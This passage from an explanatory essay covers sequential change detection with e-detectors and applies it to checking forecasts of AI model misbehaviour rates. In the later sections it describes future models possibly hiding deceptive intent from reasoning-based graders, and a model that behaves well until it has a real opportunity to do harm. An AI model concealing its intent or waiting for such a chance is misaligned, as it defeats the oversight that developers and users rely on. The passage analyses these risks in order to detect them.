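Statisticians call this problem sequential change detection, and quality-control engineers have worked on it since Walter Shewhart's control charts of 1931. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) treats it as betting. The evaluator receives a new dollar at every release, opens a new pot with it, and uses every pot to bet that the forecaster is now worse than the baseline. One pot will therefore have started when the decline began.

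Let x be the share of categories in which the forecaster was closer, and s the stake. A release multiplies every open pot by L = 1 + s(1 − 2x). The evaluator can then watch either the total of all the pots or the largest one. The total is the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, which dates from the 1960s, and the largest pot is the CUSUM statistic, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. She doesn't need to track the pots separately, because both figures start at 0 and follow simple rules:

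- new total = L × (old total + 1)
- new largest = L × (old largest or 1, whichever is greater)

Applied to the example, they give:

| | After 18 good releases | 1 miss | 2 misses | 3 misses | 4 misses | 8 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total of all pots | 3.0 | 6.0 | 10.5 | 17.2 | 27.3 | 150 |
| Largest pot | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 25.6 |

The total passes 20 at the fourth miss, and the largest pot passes 20 at the eighth. But by the fourth miss she has paid in 22 dollars, so the total would be 22 even if she had never bet. A total of 27 is therefore much weaker evidence than a wealth of 27 that grew from a single dollar.

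If the forecaster has not declined, the bets don't make money on average, so whenever the bettor stops, her expected total is at most the expected number of dollars she has paid in. Shin and colleagues call any measure with this property an e-detector. Suppose she raises the alarm when the total first reaches 20 dollars. On average she must have paid in at least 20 dollars by then, and since she pays in one dollar per release, a false alarm takes at least 20 releases on average. Statisticians call the average number of releases before a false alarm the average run length.

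This differs from the ordinary betting test, where a threshold of 20 limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%. With a detector, a forecaster exactly as good as the baseline can be certain to cause a false alarm eventually. Suppose its categories either all succeed or all fail in each release, with equal probability. Just before the alarm the total is below 20, and a release in which every category fails brings it to at most 1.5 × 21 = 31.5, so the average wait is between 20 and 31.5 releases.

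A long average time to a false alarm is a poor guarantee on its own. A rule that raises a false alarm at the first release 90% of the time and otherwise at release 1,000 has an average of about 101 releases. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that e-detectors can't behave like this, because with a threshold of b the chance of a false alarm within the first t releases is at most t/b. At a threshold of 100, the chance at the first release is at most 1%. He also shows that a detector can count only the occasions when the evaluator collects an outcome, so months without a release don't use up any of her allowance for false alarms.

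She can keep the ordinary 5% limit by dividing a single dollar among the pots instead of adding a new dollar each time. Suppose she sets aside one cent for each of the first 100 releases and raises the alarm if the total reaches $20. In the example, this takes 15 complete misses instead of four. If the record has no planned end, her shares have to keep shrinking, so a late decline takes longer to detect than an early one. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that methods which limit the probability of any false alarm often detect changes more slowly.

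### Basketball games and coin tosses

Shin and colleagues tested their detectors on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that lost most of its games after 2010 and improved when LeBron James returned in 2014. They looked for an improvement, but the same method can detect a decline. They assumed that before any change the team had at most a 49% chance of winning each game, regardless of earlier results, and tuned the detectors to find a chance above 51%. They set the threshold at 1,000, so that without a change the first false alarm would come after at least 1,000 games on average, or more than 12 regular seasons.

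The total and the largest pot both raised the alarm during the 2014–15 season. When Shin and colleagues repeated the analysis with the margin of victory or defeat in each game, the total raised the alarm on 10 March 2015, but the largest pot did so only on 6 February 2016. They recommend the total when, as here, nobody can work out a lower valid threshold for the largest pot. The example uses old data with a well-known change, so it can't show how often the method would miss a change.

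Their simulation is a better guide to detection speed. A coin's chance of landing heads changes from 50% to 60%, and each method is required to run for at least 500 tosses on average before a false alarm. They placed the change at six different moments, from the start to toss 500, and ran each case 5,000 times. One method was given the new rate in advance and used an exact threshold, and its average delay was at most about 91 tosses. A standard method that had to estimate the new rate took up to 124. The total of the pots was given only a range for the new rate, from 51% to 99%, but it detected the change about as well as the others and had the lowest rate of early false alarms in most cases.

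Even a method designed to detect a drop in success from 60% to 50% can therefore need about 90 observations to do so. If each release counts as one observation, that would take 18 years at five releases a year. A detector that tracks a single developer can realistically catch only a severe collapse.

### Quick alarms and false alarms

A lower threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. The table applies the total of the pots to the same forecaster after its 18 good releases, assuming five releases a year. A "partial decline" means that the baseline is now closer in three-quarters of the categories.

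| Threshold | Average wait for a false alarm | Chance of a false alarm in the first year | Complete misses before alarm | Releases before alarm in a partial decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | at least 2 years | at most 50% | 2 | 3 |
| 20 | at least 4 years | at most 25% | 4 | 6 |
| 50 | at least 10 years | at most 10% | 6 | 9 |
| 100 | at least 20 years | at most 5% | 8 | 12 |

Raising the threshold from 10 to 100 makes the guaranteed limit on false alarms ten times stricter, but it adds nine releases to the delay in detecting a partial decline. The delay grows with the logarithm of the threshold, and a better method can't avoid this. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) proves that, when the average wait before a false alarm is long, the shortest possible delay is about the logarithm of that wait divided by a measure of how much the change alters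 the outcomes. Nine more observations take about half a minute on a website that records a thousand outcomes an hour, but they can take almost two years for someone who judges forecasts of AI models.

*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that no method is fastest at detecting a change for every possible date of the change. Lorden therefore proposed judging methods by their worst average delay. The evaluator may prefer to start from the consequences of each kind of mistake. After a false alarm, the developer goes back to manual review for a few months while someone checks the forecaster. After a missed decline, the developer may go on releasing models on the strength of bad forecasts. If a missed decline is much worse, a threshold of 10 seems reasonable, even though its guarantee is weak. A forecaster that is usually better than the baseline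 will have a lower rate of false alarms than the figures in the table, because those figures also have to cover a forecaster that is only as good as the baseline.

She can also investigate a bad miss immediately. After the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking, Williams and colleagues needed only one release to find a likely cause, while the detector would have needed several to raise an alarm.

### A new kind of model

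A detector can flag a decline only after some forecasts have failed. People who rely on a forecaster usually care about the next release, and sometimes that release is a new kind of model, such as the first one that can work on a computer for days without supervision. A large wealth is very little evidence about this case.

Suppose the evaluator's wealth has reached a million after many releases of chat models. One hypothesis is that the forecaster will do equally well on the new kind of model. Another is that it was just as good on every chat model but will fail from now on. Both hypotheses give the same probability to everything that has happened so far, so a bet on one against the other still has a wealth of exactly 1, however long the record is. The statistical guarantee covers only bets that have already been settled. To extend it to the next case, she must also assume that this case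 resembles the past ones in whatever made the forecasts succeed.

OpenAI's method makes forecasts by replaying old conversations with the new model, so its record applies only if users keep asking for similar things. Williams and colleagues list reasons they might not, including new applications, new third-party tools, world events and seasonal changes. They also say that their results are not evidence that the method is robust to step changes in what models can do. Their forecasts cover only the Thinking models of the GPT-5 series, in ChatGPT, between August 2025 and March 2026.

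The graders also have to remain accurate. For deceptive behaviour they often rely on the model's written reasoning to reveal its intent, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent. If the graders failed in this way, it would be especially hard to notice, because the same graders produce both the forecast and the outcome. If a new model conceals its deception, they will miss it both in the simulation before release and in the real conversations afterwards. The two rates will agree, so the forecaster will beat the baseline, the evaluator's wealth will grow, and a change detector won't raise an alarm. To catch this, someone has to check the outcomes by a method that doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, such as comparing the model's claims about its work with logs of what it did.

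### Evidence for carrying a record forward

An evaluator can test parts of the premise before a release. Williams and colleagues did this for coding agents, which may make hundreds of calls to outside tools in one task. They took about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to its coding tool Codex, and had a second AI model imitate the tools' responses. An AI judge then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. With the basic simulator, the judge picked the simulation 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the simulator more information, including the original conversation, the matching version of the code and a database of past tool responses. This is good evidence that they can imitate the environment for this kind of work, but it doesn't show whether the resulting forecasts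 of misbehaviour are accurate.

Tests on unfamiliar data show how forecasts get worse as conditions change. On its alignment research blog, OpenAI reports forecasts for several of its models based on WildChat, the public collection of older conversations. The behaviours' rates spanned a factor of 10,000, and 95% of the forecasts were within about a factor of 11 of the real rate. If the forecast is 10 incidents per 100,000 replies, the real rate could thus be anywhere from about 1 to 110. That is accurate enough to tell a rare problem from a common one, but often not to tell whether a problem is getting worse. In a related test, Williams and colleagues hid the models' reasoning from the graders, and the average error for misconduct rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

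The best evidence would come from predictions registered specifically for changes in the type of model. The evaluator would define these changes in advance, for example "a developer's first model that can control a web browser" or "a developer's first model that remembers users between conversations". The forecaster would file its predictions before each such release. The evaluator would bet on these releases from a separate pot, so that easy successes on ordinary updates couldn't make up for failures on new types of model. Her claim would then be about how well the forecaster handles new types.

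This evidence would arrive slowly. At a stake of 0.5, she needs eight crossings in a row with the forecaster closer in every category. If five developers each made one such change a year, eight crossings would take more than a year and a half. Developers tend to copy each other, so several may add the same feature within a few months. A forecaster who understands that feature may succeed or fail with all of them at once, and in that case she should treat those crossings as a single bet.

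The baseline is harder to choose at a crossing, because the previous model's rate may not exist, as with browser misuse in a model that had no browser. She could use the average rate at which other developers' models misbehaved when they first got the feature, or the old model's rate for the most similar behaviour. Either is defensible if she files it beforehand.

Even after a long run of successes at crossings, we would still need an assumption to trust the forecaster at the next one. Instead of assuming that the next model resembles the last ones, we would assume that the next change resembles earlier changes, which is easier to believe for a modest change than for a very large one.

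### Failures too rare to count

A record is also of little use for very rare failures. OpenAI's audit for new kinds of misbehaviour could reliably detect only those that occurred in at least 0.00286% of replies, or about 1 in 35,000. This threshold is for up to 10 new kinds, with at most a 5% chance of missing any of them.

Behaviour below this floor can still affect many people. If a chat service gives 100 million replies a day, a fault in 2 of every 100,000 replies would be below the floor but occur 2,000 times a day.

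Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing one. A 95% chance would require about 30 million conversations, and the grader would still have to recognise the failure. By the same arithmetic, if a perfect grader finds no cases in 700,000 replies after release, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 230,000.

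Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where failures are likely, then correcting for the bias. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is of a risky type, and all the failures occur in that type. The failure rate within that type is then 1 in 10,000, so 100,000 simulated conversations of that type would contain about 10 failures. The developer multiplies the measured rate by one thousandth to get the overall rate. But this works only if the developer already knows which conversations are risky. If a failure depends on something only the new model can do, the old conversations may never trigger it, however the developer samples them.

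Some failures must not occur even once, such as an AI model helping someone to release a dangerous pathogen. Suppose a forecaster gives this a 1% chance at each release, and the baseline gives it 2%. Each release without a disaster multiplies the evaluator's wealth by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01. She would need 296 such releases to reach 20, which would take 59 years at five releases a year. A disaster would only halve her wealth, so it too would give little evidence about which of the two was right.

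She could test the forecaster on milder events instead, such as how often a model gives partial help with a dangerous request. These are common enough to build a record, but relying on that record means assuming that whatever causes the mild failures also causes the catastrophic ones. A model that deliberately behaves well until it has a real opportunity to do harm would break this assumption while showing few or no mild failures. Developers therefore need other protection against catastrophic failures, such as stress tests that try to provoke them and limits on what the model can reach.
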